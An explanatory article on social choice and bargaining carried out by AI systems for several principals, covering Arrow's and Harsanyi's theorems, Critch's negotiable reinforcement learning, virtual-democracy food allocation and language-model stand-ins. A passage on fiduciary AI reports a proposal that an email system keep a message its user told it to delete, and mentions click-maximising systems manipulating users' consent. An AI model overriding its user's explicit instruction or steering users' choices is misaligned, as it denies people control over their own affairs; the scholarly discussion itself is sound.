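# Machine-implementable social choice: bargaining and voting carried out by AI systems for people

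## What it means for software to carry out a collective choice

Social choice theory is the study of how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision. Bargaining theory covers the related case in which each party is free to refuse an agreement. Machine-implementable social choice covers both cases when software carries out the procedure.

Suppose a couple buys one household robot. She tells it to cook, he tells it to mend his bicycle, and it has time for one job or a bit of each. Someone must have decided beforehand how the robot weighs one owner's instructions against the other's. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) discusses this case alongside one in which two states, allies or adversaries, consider jointly deploying a single extremely powerful AI system. The two cases are formally alike. In both, the parties can also refuse to share. The couple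 can buy two robots, and each state can rush to build its own system.

### The basic terms

A *principal* is a person, company or state on whose behalf a system decides. The robot has two, whom we will call Ruth and Tom. Invented numbers for their evening will illustrate the other terms.

| What the robot does | Value to Ruth | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks all evening | 10 | 2 |
| Mends the bicycle all evening | 1 | 10 |
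| Some of each | 7 | 7 |
| Stays in its dock | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a *utility function*, a set of numbers that represent how much a principal values each outcome, including under risk. The numbers hold more information than a ranking. For example, Ruth's 7 means that she is indifferent between the mixed evening and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of cooking and a 1/3 chance of bicycle repair, because 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7. But the numbers have no natural unit, so Ruth's whole column multiplied by ten would describe the same preferences, including those over gambles.

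A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a principal assigns before the system starts to observe the world, such as the probability that there is food in the house. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Cook if there is food, otherwise mend the bicycle" is a simple policy. A principal with a prior and a utility function can calculate the expected utility of any policy.

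A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Each principal judges how well off a policy would make her *ex ante*, using her own beliefs before the system has acted. Leaving the robot in its dock is not Pareto optimal, but having it cook all evening is, even though Tom gets almost nothing. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak requirement. Critch points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, and that one would hardly expect two nations to agree on such a policy.

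Ruth can't insist on an evening of cooking if Tom would do better without an agreement. His best alternative to a negotiated agreement is called his *BATNA*, or the disagreement point in bargaining theory. Suppose either of them could buy a small robot alone, and each values this at 4. Tom will then turn down an evening of cooking, which is worth only 2 to him. Many other agreements still give both of them at least 4. For example, the mixed evening gives each of them 7, and a lottery with a one-in-five chance of cooking and otherwise the mixed evening gives Ruth 7.6 and Tom 6. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one agreement from the feasible ones, given the BATNAs.

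A *voting rule* takes a ballot from each principal, usually a ranking of the options, and returns a winner. It works poorly for two principals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows majority rule for two voters and two options in a four-row table, and both rows where the voters disagree are ties. Voting becomes useful with larger groups, but it has other problems there.

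### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known trouble takes three people and three options. One person ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle and no option comes out on top. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer procedure could always turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

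- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences prevail whatever the others want.
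- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs meets all of them except social ordering. Most familiar voting methods for three or more options fail independence instead.

The theorem covers procedures that take only rankings as input. Arrow thought this restriction proper, since "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that the impossibility remains even if people provide numbers like those in the table above, as long as each person's numbers are on a private scale. It disappears once there is some accepted way to compare people, for example by the size of their gains and losses.

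Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from preferences over gambles. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists the conditions of his aggregation theorem separately, which helps to see what each of them does. Every individual ranks gambles by expected utility. The planner, meaning whoever or whatever decides for the group, does so too. And if all the individuals are indifferent between two gambles, the planner is indifferent as well, a condition with the name of *Pareto indifference*. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, give or take a constant:

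$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

To prove this, we can plot each gamble as a point whose coordinates are the individuals' expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, the planner values two gambles equally if they share a point, so the planner's valuation depends only on the point. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, the resulting point lies halfway between theirs. Since the planner also values gambles by their expected utility, the resulting value lies halfway between their values. A valuation that behaves this way for every mixture must be linear in the coordinates, which makes it a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

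Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions behind this theorem "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). They may be, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the planner must prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive. Making them equal requires a further condition, impartiality. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that when the individuals' preferences are diverse enough, any expected-utility preference over the menu is some linear combination of theirs, so Pareto indifference excludes no such preference.

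In the household example, let Ruth's weight be *w* and Tom's 1 − *w*. The robot cooks all evening if *w* is above 5/8, mends the bicycle all evening if *w* is below 1/3, and does some of each in between. With equal weights, it therefore splits the evening. Multiplying Tom's column by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but with equal weights the robot now spends the whole evening on the bicycle. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. Arrow's worry about adding utilities applies to this theorem too, although the theorem seemed to avoid it.

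Harsanyi's result also requires the individuals to agree on the probabilities, a condition usually left implicit. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that when principals have different priors, a Pareto optimal policy generally needs weights that shift as the system makes observations.

### From a theorem to a program

The phrase "machine implementable social choice theory" comes from the closing pages of these two papers. Critch remarked that his proof used only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra, and took this as a sign that there were more easy results to find in the area. He did not define the phrase, but a workable reading is that a procedure is machine-implementable when its designers have specified it fully enough for software to run it, using inputs the software can obtain and within the computation available to it, which is much more than a theorem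 needs.

The inputs are the most obvious gap. A theorem can begin with "let $U_1$ be the utility function of person 1", but people cannot supply theirs to a machine. Critch concluded that a machine would have to learn people's utility functions, and probably their priors as well. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system that learns a model of people's preferences in advance and aggregates them when an ethical dilemma comes up. Learned preferences will contain errors, so a planner who works from them will sometimes go against what everybody wants. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to something close to a weighted sum. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the weights are the ones the principals had in mind.

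A program also needs a rule for every case it might meet. In social choice theory, an aggregation rule maps inputs to outputs for a fixed group and a fixed decision, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different mathematical objects. Software for Ruth and Tom needs instructions that cover ties and the change from two people to three if Ruth's mother moves in. Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of preferences. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, which gives 13³ = 2,197 combinations for three people, and a program that lacks an answer for one of them will either stop or do something nobody agreed to. Arrow's reason for the condition was that people choose the procedure before they know the preferences, and programmers are in the same position. But the condition can be too strong. If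 the task is to divide a pie among people whom everyone knows to be selfish, the rule need not cover people who want a smaller slice.

Software must also be able to compute the choice. Written out as a table, majority rule for thirty voters and two options has 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion, but a computer only needs to add up thirty votes. Not every rule has such a shortcut. How hard it is to find the winner under a given rule is one of the main topics of computational social choice, which Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues survey in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*. A policy can require an even larger table. A system that can receive any of ten observations at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations, too many for anyone to write its policy down line by line.

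That example brings in time, which the classical theorems mostly leave out. Arrow's framework has fixed people and fixed options, so it doesn't cover recurring elections with new candidates and voters each time, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if no good method exists for voting even once, there is presumably none for voting repeatedly. A robot makes decisions continually and learns as it goes. Critch objected that Harsanyi's setting has no place for decisions that depend on later observations, so the principals in Critch's version bargain over a whole policy.

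Finally, the output has to bind. A theorem ends with the chosen outcome, but in the kitchen Tom can still unplug the robot at nine o'clock. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) counts commitment among the key capabilities that cooperation needs, because parties to a deal often have reasons to renege. In one of its examples, a driver in heavy traffic may be willing to make room for another who wants to cross several lanes, but only if the other driver commits to moving on instead of staying in front.

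### One shared system, or a delegate for each side

Critch, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had in mind a *jointly owned system*, one AI system that acts for several principals at once. The principals settle its policy before they switch it on. Much of their bargaining is about *priority weights*, the numbers by which the system multiplies each principal's expected utility when it decides. Critch and Russell's examples include office software that a team controls jointly, household robots that a family controls, and a web-based security system that several companies or nations share. They expected people to choose such products over separate ones only if sharing was attractive enough. In *New paper*, its announcement of Critch's result, MIRI hoped for policies that every party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

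The other design gives each principal a *delegate*, an AI agent that negotiates or votes for that principal only. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) proposes such agents in response to a different problem, low turnout. When Madrid let its citizens vote online on the renovation of a major square, 8% of those eligible took part. Grandi's "voting avatars" would follow the debates and cast votes on each citizen's behalf. He describes one in a short story about Sylvia, who votes directly on a few matters a month. Her avatar learns from these votes, from her emails and from talking to her, but it also makes mistakes. It once suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies because she had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity, and she had to spend five minutes correcting it.

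Grandi also saw a theoretical advantage in delegates, which could use voting methods too laborious for people, such as repeated rounds of voting in search of wider agreement. He hoped, too, that theorems that assume perfectly rational voters might fit software better than they fit citizens. That looks optimistic for any agent that learns its principal's views from her browsing. He acknowledged several difficulties: keeping the data secure, preventing vote buying, getting an avatar to explain itself, and establishing the legal standing of agents' decisions.

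The two designs are difficult in different ways. Owners of a shared system have to trust one machine with their real preferences, and they have to get its policy right at the start. Delegates let each side keep its preferences private, but they still need a voting rule or a bargaining procedure among themselves, and something that holds everyone to the result. In Grandi's story an elected central authority enforces the result, but two rival states have no such authority available.

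Both designs are closer to current practice than the example of Mars colonies might suggest. An and Du (2026) observe in *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine-learning systems already combine many people's conflicting preferences into single decisions in auctions, resource allocation and the alignment of large language models. A language model that its developers have trained on the judgements of thousands of people is arguably already a shared system, although those people never bargained over it.

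### Critch's six open problems

Critch regarded Pareto optimality as a desirable condition and far from a complete solution. He listed six problems that stood between his theorem and a satisfactory framework for negotiation, in order of increasing difficulty by his own estimate:

1. *BATNA dominance*: the policy should give every principal at least as much as she would expect without a deal, which Pareto optimality does not guarantee.
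2. *Targeting a specific pair of expected utilities*: several policies can tie for the highest weighted sum, and the weights alone cannot then single out the division that the principals want.
3. *Information trade*: a principal who knows less may wish to give up some control over the system in return for what the other knows, and the two need an efficient procedure for the exchange.
4. *Learning priors and utility functions*: the system has to learn what people want and believe, while those people know that it is learning and may act so as to teach it.
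5. *Incentive compatibility*: honest reporting should serve each principal best, yet Ruth may gain by exaggerating how good her BATNA is.
6. *A decision theory for machines that can be copied or simulated*: Critch's model draws a clean line between the machine and its environment, and where that line fails the principals might unwittingly choose a policy that is open to extortion.

The targeting problem arises even in the household example. If Ruth's weight is exactly 5/8, cooking all evening, the mixed evening and every lottery between them all score 7. If she and Tom had agreed on the lottery worth 7.6 to her and 6 to him, no weights would make the robot carry out that particular lottery.

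The list does not include binding the parties. Critch's model assumes that once the principals have chosen a policy, the machine will follow it to the end. The paper with Russell mentions the difficulty briefly in two places. It notes that a contract that in effect settles bets between its parties helps only if they remain willing to uphold it once the outcomes are known. It also notes that real principals usually continue to live in the same world as their machine and have some control over it.

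## Whose preferences count and how the machine learns them

Someone must first decide whose wishes the household robot will weigh. Ruth and Tom own it, but the neighbours hear the drill when it mends the bicycle late at night. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that anyone who builds an AI system to follow the aggregate views of a group must decide, before the system starts, whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what each of those people thinks (*measurement*), and how to combine the results (*aggregation*).

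### Decisions that come before any voting

A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. They may enjoy speed, while almost everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. Baum cites a study in which the programming of such cars changed their energy efficiency per mile by up to 13%, which would make a very large difference across a global fleet. Standing is harder to settle for children, future generations and AI systems. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Future generations cannot vote, although they may vastly outnumber the living. If AI systems ever qualify for standing, anyone could make enough copies of them to outvote everybody else.

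How preferences are measured can change the result just as much. In 41 studies of how people weigh present against future gains, the discount rates ran from −6%, at which a later gain counts for more than an immediate one, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Baum attributes much of this spread to differences in how the researchers measured the rates. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would learn to speed if it recorded her driving, but to save energy if it asked her how she thinks she should drive, and either result could be defended as her true view.

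His example of aggregation gone wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. The most persistent users therefore had the most influence, and Tay soon produced obscenities that many other people did not want. Giving every user an equal say might have worked better.

Designers cannot leave all these decisions to the system itself, because a vote on who gets to vote needs an initial set of voters. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers who adopt social choice to avoid imposing their own ethics can only partly succeed, and that those who adopt it to avoid thinking about ethics fail. He also claims that the three decisions can matter more than whether a system uses social choice at all. For example, one car might follow the aggregate views of everyone with standing, and another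 a fixed utilitarian code. Both will probably save energy if they count future generations, and both may speed if they do not.

That comparison works because the outcome depends almost entirely on standing. When everyone knows who the principals are, as with Ruth and Tom, a robot that asks them will behave very differently from one that follows its manufacturer's idea of a good evening. In some settings the law names the principals. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) adapts Baum's three decisions to systems whose operators have a legal duty of loyalty and care. The directors of a Delaware company owe that duty to its shareholders, and a data intermediary in the European Union owes it to the people whose data it handles.

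Social choice theory can also help decide whose preferences count and how to measure them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point to research on selecting citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population, on electing representatives, and on letting people pass their vote to someone they trust. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to decide even how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone must still convene the council, so Baum is right that the first step cannot be neutral. But his example of women's suffrage also shows that a voting process can correct its initial exclusions, while a fixed ethical code has no comparable way to correct itself.

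### From answers to a model of each person

Once the designers have chosen the principals, the system has to learn what each principal wants. Typically a principal compares pairs of options, or the system records choices she has already made. An algorithm then fits a model to those choices. When a new case comes up, the system uses the model's predictions instead of asking the principal.

The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues learned in this way what self-driving cars should do when a crash is unavoidable. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two accidents, and covered 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. That is about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the "few dozen" that the general method calls for. The system treats every accident as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages. It assumes that a person's utility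 for an option varies randomly around a mean, and that the mean is a weighted sum of the features. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, named after two of its originators. With the variance that Noothigattu and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers option *x* to option *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(\mu_x - \mu_y)$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the two means and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%.

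In an invented example, a volunteer delivers donated food, and the algorithm has learned from her past answers a weight of −0.2 for each kilometre of driving and +0.1 for each day since a pantry last received anything. One pantry is 5 km away and has waited 10 days, so its mean utility is −1 + 1 = 0. Another is 2 km away and has waited one day, so its mean utility is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. From the difference of 0.3, the model predicts with 62% confidence that she would choose the first pantry. It can make this prediction even if she has never heard of either pantry, because it needs only their features.

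Past behaviour is easier to collect than answers to questions, but it is more ambiguous. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that infer someone's goals by finding the ones that would make their actions the best choices. Its basic weakness, as Benthall and Shekman describe it, is that many different goals fit the same behaviour. If Ruth always has the robot cook at seven, she may want to eat at seven or to have the kitchen free by eight. The problem gets worse when people act irrationally, because the methods then cannot identify their goals without further assumptions about the kind of mistakes they make.

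Developers of large language models also fit a model to human comparisons, usually of two answers to the same prompt. But the standard method fits one *reward model* to everyone's comparisons together and treats disagreement as noise around a single true standard. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this aggregates people's preferences implicitly, in a way that is opaque or flawed. With a separate model for each person, someone can at least choose openly how to combine their preferences.

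### Virtual democracy and a food-donation system

*Virtual democracy* systems predict the preferences of individual voters and apply a voting rule to the predictions. In the car project, Noothigattu and colleagues had to merge the individual models into one summary model, because a car cannot query more than a million of them in a split second. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked on a case with fewer voters and more time, where the models could stay separate.

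WeBuildAI came out of a collaboration, begun in 2017, with a non-profit organisation that distributes donated food. The system was built to decide which recipient, such as a food pantry or a housing authority, should get each donation. Its voters were donors, recipients, employees, and the volunteers who drive the food. Each voter compared roughly 100 pairs of recipients, using information about the donation and seven features of each recipient, such as its distance from the donor and the date of its last donation. The resulting models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

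For each donation, the system predicted how every voter would rank hundreds of recipients and combined the rankings with Borda count, a rule that awards points by position. Clicking on a recommended recipient brought up an explanation that gave its average position in each voter group's predicted rankings and the features that made it stand out, such as coming eighth for driving distance. The voters also decided how much weight each of the four groups should have. This partly answers Baum, but somebody still had to choose the groups, which did not include the people who would eat the food.

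With 200 recipients there are 19,900 pairs, so a model with 90% accuracy puts almost 2,000 pairs in the wrong order for each voter. How much this affects the group's result depends on which pairs are wrong. Kahng and colleagues assume that a model often confuses recipients that are close in a voter's true ranking and seldom confuses those that are far apart. They prove that under this assumption Borda count is very unlikely to swap two recipients whose true scores differ by a moderate margin, and that the risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, swaps quickly became rarer as the true margin grew, and none occurred at the three lowest noise levels.

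Rules that follow the majority on each pair are less safe, even when the majority is clear. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters rank a shelter first and a pantry second, while the other 45 rank the pantry first and the shelter last among many options. If the models swap neighbouring options one time in five but never confuse first with last, about 11 of the 55 shelter voters will appear to prefer the pantry, and none of the 45 will appear to prefer the shelter. The pantry then wins by 56 to 44, and adding voters makes this wrong result more certain. The numbers are invented, but the proof by Kahng and colleagues uses a case built like this.

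The theorem about Borda count also assumes that one voter's model errs independently of another's, because its proof multiplies the voters' error probabilities together. Models fitted separately to each person's answers may come close to meeting this assumption, but models that share most of their training could err in the same direction for many people. In that case, having more voters gives no protection.

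### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

A hundred comparisons is a lot to ask of anyone, and a language model may learn more from a few sentences of opinion. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take a person's part in a group discussion. They define a set of stand-ins as representing a group well if the procedure leads to outcomes that are worth as much to the members as the outcomes they would have reached themselves. A stand-in therefore doesn't have to write exactly what the person would have written, since much of anyone's wording has no effect on the decision.

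The data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who met online in groups of three to five to discuss divisive political questions. Each participant wrote an opinion. A mediator, a language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted a consensus statement, each participant wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters as stand-ins to write the critiques. They tested the stand-ins on 462 people and 330 discussions kept out of the training data.

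One participant in a discussion of a wealth tax supported the tax but warned that the wealthy would leave if it was too severe. The small fine-tuned model's critique expressed only agreement and praise for the draft for capturing "the nuances of the issue well". The large fine-tuned model's critique expressed agreement and included the warning about people leaving the country. Across the test set, fine-tuning and larger model size both made the critiques more representative.

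The researchers then gave the mediator the artificial critiques and compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. With fine-tuned stand-ins, the statement's estimated value to participants fell little or not at all, even when stand-ins replaced the whole group. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse. When a separate language model compared the statements, the small model without fine-tuning fell 13% short of the ceiling if it replaced one person and 30% short if it replaced everyone.

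These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. Each stand-in was given the person's own written opinion on the same question and only had to react to a draft. Another model estimated how much the participants would have valued each statement, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed it. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this and call for validation by people. They also recommend using the stand-ins to simulate group decisions, but warn against deploying them in place of accountable humans.

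The mediator also makes the test less informative about people whose views are far from the middle of the group. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that it tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest, which probably explains why replacing one person changed so little. A stand-in for someone with unusual views could therefore get those views wrong and still score well, because the mediator would have disregarded the real person's critique too. The headline averages do not compare groups, but the data would allow it, because a questionnaire recorded each participant's age, ethnicity, education, income, religion and politics.

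In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses language models to predict which projects will be popular, and compares this with attempts to predict individual voters. It cites a 2024 study in which Gudiño and colleagues correctly predicted between 68% and 77% of individual choices between two proposals, and slightly fewer when both came from the same political candidate. Predictions of the total vote were more reliable. But some voting rules for budgets, such as the method of equal shares, depend on which voters approved which projects, so accurate totals are not enough.

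Totals can be more accurate than the individual predictions behind them because errors in opposite directions cancel, but this depends on whose views the model gets wrong. Suppose that 60% of residents support a park. If the model is right about 70% of supporters and 70% of opponents, it will predict 54% support (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), which is too low but still a majority. Now suppose that it is right about 60% of supporters and 85% of opponents. It is still right about 70% of all residents, but it predicts only 42% support, and the park loses. Because overall accuracy is the same in both cases, anyone using such predictions to make decisions should ask for the accuracy within each group. That accuracy may be poor, since Jarrett and colleagues note that models prompted with demographic profiles can capture the general sentiment of large groups but become less reliable at a finer level.

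### Putting two people's utilities on one scale

Even if the robot had perfect models of Ruth's and Tom's preferences, it would lack the common scale it needs to weight them equally. Neither has ever chosen between being Ruth with dinner and being Tom with a working bicycle, so the data don't show how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of his.

The Thurstone–Mosteller model doesn't solve this. Its numbers have a definite size, but their unit is the person's own inconsistency. If Tom picks the bicycle over cleaning 98% of the time, the model puts the two jobs about 2 units apart. If Ruth picks cooking over cleaning 69% of the time, it puts her two jobs 0.5 units apart. Tom may have four times as much at stake, or he may just answer more carefully.

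Designers can make a related mistake when they pool everyone's answers. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, and derived weights from how often the workers preferred each type. Noothigattu and colleagues object to interpreting such weights as how much society benefits from treating a patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that does not mean treating the young patient is worth nine times as much.

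Designers usually deal with the missing scale by *normalisation*, which means rescaling each person's numbers to a common standard. Two standards that sound fair both set each person's worst option to 0. One then sets the best option to 1, and the other makes each person's numbers add up to 1. In the following invented example, the robot has time for one job.

| Job | Ruth | Tom | Total if each scale runs from 0 to 1 | Total if each person's numbers add up to 1 |
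|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | **0.83** |
| Mend the bicycle | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Clean the hall | 2 | 9 | **1.10** | 0.64 |

The robot cleans the hall under the first standard and cooks under the second. The second standard makes each person's numbers add up to 1, so Tom has to divide his between the bicycle and the hall, which he likes almost equally, while Ruth can put most of hers on cooking. The first standard doesn't penalise Tom for being easy to please, but it lets an option that nobody can have change the decision. Suppose the list also includes building Tom an electric bicycle, which he values at 40 and Ruth at 0, but the robot doesn't have the parts to build it tonight. The value of a clean hall to Tom then falls from 0.9 to 9/40, or about 0.23, and the robot cooks.

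Choosing a standard is an ethical decision of the kind Baum describes, because each standard reflects a view of what it means to give two people an equal say. More data about Ruth and Tom would not show which one is right. There is little legal guidance on how to calculate the balance. Benthall and Shekman explain that trustees who serve several beneficiaries have a duty of impartiality, but it only forbids them to let self-interest or favouritism influence the balance, and does not require equal treatment.

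Designers could ask people directly how strongly they feel, and some proposals depend on this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Baum points out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is difficult for some values. One person may hold that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute excessively, and another that nobody should ever be told how to drive. Taken literally, both preferences are infinitely strong. The system can cap their strength, but then it misrepresents what both people believe. Voting on rankings avoids asking about strength, although a rule like Borda count in effect treats the gaps between neighbouring positions as equal.

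### Stated preferences, interests and reasons

So far the aim has been to predict what a person would choose, but some lawyers and philosophers think a system acting for someone should aim at something else.

Fiduciaries, such as trustees and doctors, must act loyally for someone else. The law contains two models of this loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, while the best-interests model gives the fiduciary more discretion to act for the beneficiary's good. Benthall and Shekman favour best interests for AI systems with fiduciary duties, because users cannot foresee everything a complex system might do and so cannot give complete instructions. For example, an email provider might disobey an instruction to delete a message by keeping it for a while, in case the user deleted it by accident. Users can also be manipulated. A system trained to maximise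 clicks can learn to present choices so that users consent to things they do not understand, and their recorded choices then partly reflect the system's influence. People also often want a fiduciary for decisions they cannot handle well themselves, which makes their past behaviour a poor guide to their interests.

The obvious objection is that someone has to decide what a person's interests are. In some fields the law sets a standard. American trustees, for example, must invest as a prudent investor would, a rule based on modern portfolio theory. No such standard exists for most political questions, or for how Ruth should spend her evening.

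One way around this is to ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* would have a superintelligent machine work this out for humanity as a whole. Baum doubts that longer reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children. This implies that humanity should die out, a view few people start with. Designers would also have to decide whether the imagined reflection takes place alone or in a group, and for how long, and each choice could change the result. Ruth and Tom would also be unable to check whether the robot had extrapolated correctly.

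Reasons offer more modest help. Suppose Tom tells the robot to mend the bicycle because he believes that Ruth has already eaten. If she hasn't, his reason is a better guide to what he wants than his instruction. Comparisons and past choices do not record reasons, but free text can, as in the critique about the wealth tax. A mediator who knows *why* somebody has doubts about a tax can try to draft a milder one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable by developers. In 2024 they judged that open-ended comments met the first two conditions but not yet the third. The mediator in the British discussions did use such comments, at least for drafting statements. People's explanations can be wrong or incomplete, and a system that relies on them will inherit those faults.

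All three approaches sometimes require asking the person. Benthall and Shekman list adequate requests for user input among the duties that other writers have proposed for AI assistants. How often to ask depends on the stakes and on how confident the model is. Suppose a wrong choice would reduce Ruth's utility by 5 units and an interruption would reduce it by 1. If the model is 62% confident, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.38 × 5 = 1.9, so the robot should ask. At 95% confidence the expected loss is 0.25, so it should not ask. In a large vote there is less reason to ask, because one person's answer rarely changes the result. But if every delegate reasons that way, nobody is asked, and an error shared by all the models goes unnoticed.

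The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is justified, which is doubtful if Ruth has changed her mind since her last answer. The voting avatar in Grandi's story partly addresses this problem by showing Sylvia a short summary of its reasons for a proposed vote and a list of her past decisions on related issues. It also displays a yellow warning when the vote clashes with her earlier positions. Sylvia ignores the warning about her vote on global freezing because she is not a public figure and nobody will hold her to what she said about the energy market two months ago.

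## One machine serving people who disagree about the facts

Suppose the household robot has learned exactly how much Ruth and Tom value each job, and somebody has settled how to compare their scales. They may still disagree about the facts. Ruth is 90% sure that it will rain all week, which would make a mended bicycle useless, while Tom is 80% sure that it will stay dry. Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes a shared forecast and provides no rule for choosing between theirs.

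The robot could average the two forecasts or make its own. Critch instead asked which policies are Pareto optimal when Ruth and Tom, before switching the robot on, each judge them by their own forecast. He proved that such a policy gives more and more priority to the wishes of whoever was better at predicting what the robot observes. Desai, Critch and Russell call this framework *negotiable reinforcement learning* in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

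### Two outlooks on one decision problem

The theorem describes the machine's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. At each step the machine receives an observation that depends on the world's current state, then takes an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the action. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the number of steps, and the probabilities of the starting states, the observations and the moves between states. It also includes a utility function, which Critch and Russell apply to the whole sequence of states, so it need not be a sum of separate rewards.

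The two principals, whom the papers call Alice and Bob, each have a POMDP that contains their beliefs and wishes. The POMDPs must agree on what the machine can do, what it can observe and how many steps it takes, so that the same policy is defined in both. Everything else can differ, even the list of possible states. Any policy π then has one expected utility, $E_1[U_1;\pi]$, under Alice's beliefs and wishes and another, $E_2[U_2;\pi]$, under Bob's.

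The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They have heard each other out and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from a common prior cannot disagree in this way, but Critch considers a common prior very unrealistic because people differ in their genes and culture. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he was almost as doubtful about common knowledge of a disagreement. In his experience, people who seem to have reached a stable disagreement always uncover some confusion or missing information if they keep talking. If he is right, few real principals meet the conditions of his theorem.

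### From two problems to one

The proof starts by letting the machine mix policies. Before its first action, it may draw a random number, use it to choose between two policies, and then follow the chosen one to the end. If we plot policies by their two expected utilities, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, a 50:50 mixture lies halfway between its two policies, so the points fill a convex polygon. The Pareto optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. Through each point of that edge runs a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side, and the slope of the line supplies a pair of weights. So a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1, it maximises

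$$w_1E_1[U_1;\pi]+w_2E_2[U_2;\pi]$$

A zero weight causes a small problem. Suppose that Bob has no weight and that Alice has eaten enough. The formula then allows the machine to throw the leftovers away, although Bob would like them. This policy meets the weak definition of Pareto optimality that Critch used in his first paper, because no other policy is better for both of them. It fails the usual definition, which Critch and Russell adopted, because Bob could gain without making Alice worse off. The problem doesn't arise when both weights are positive.

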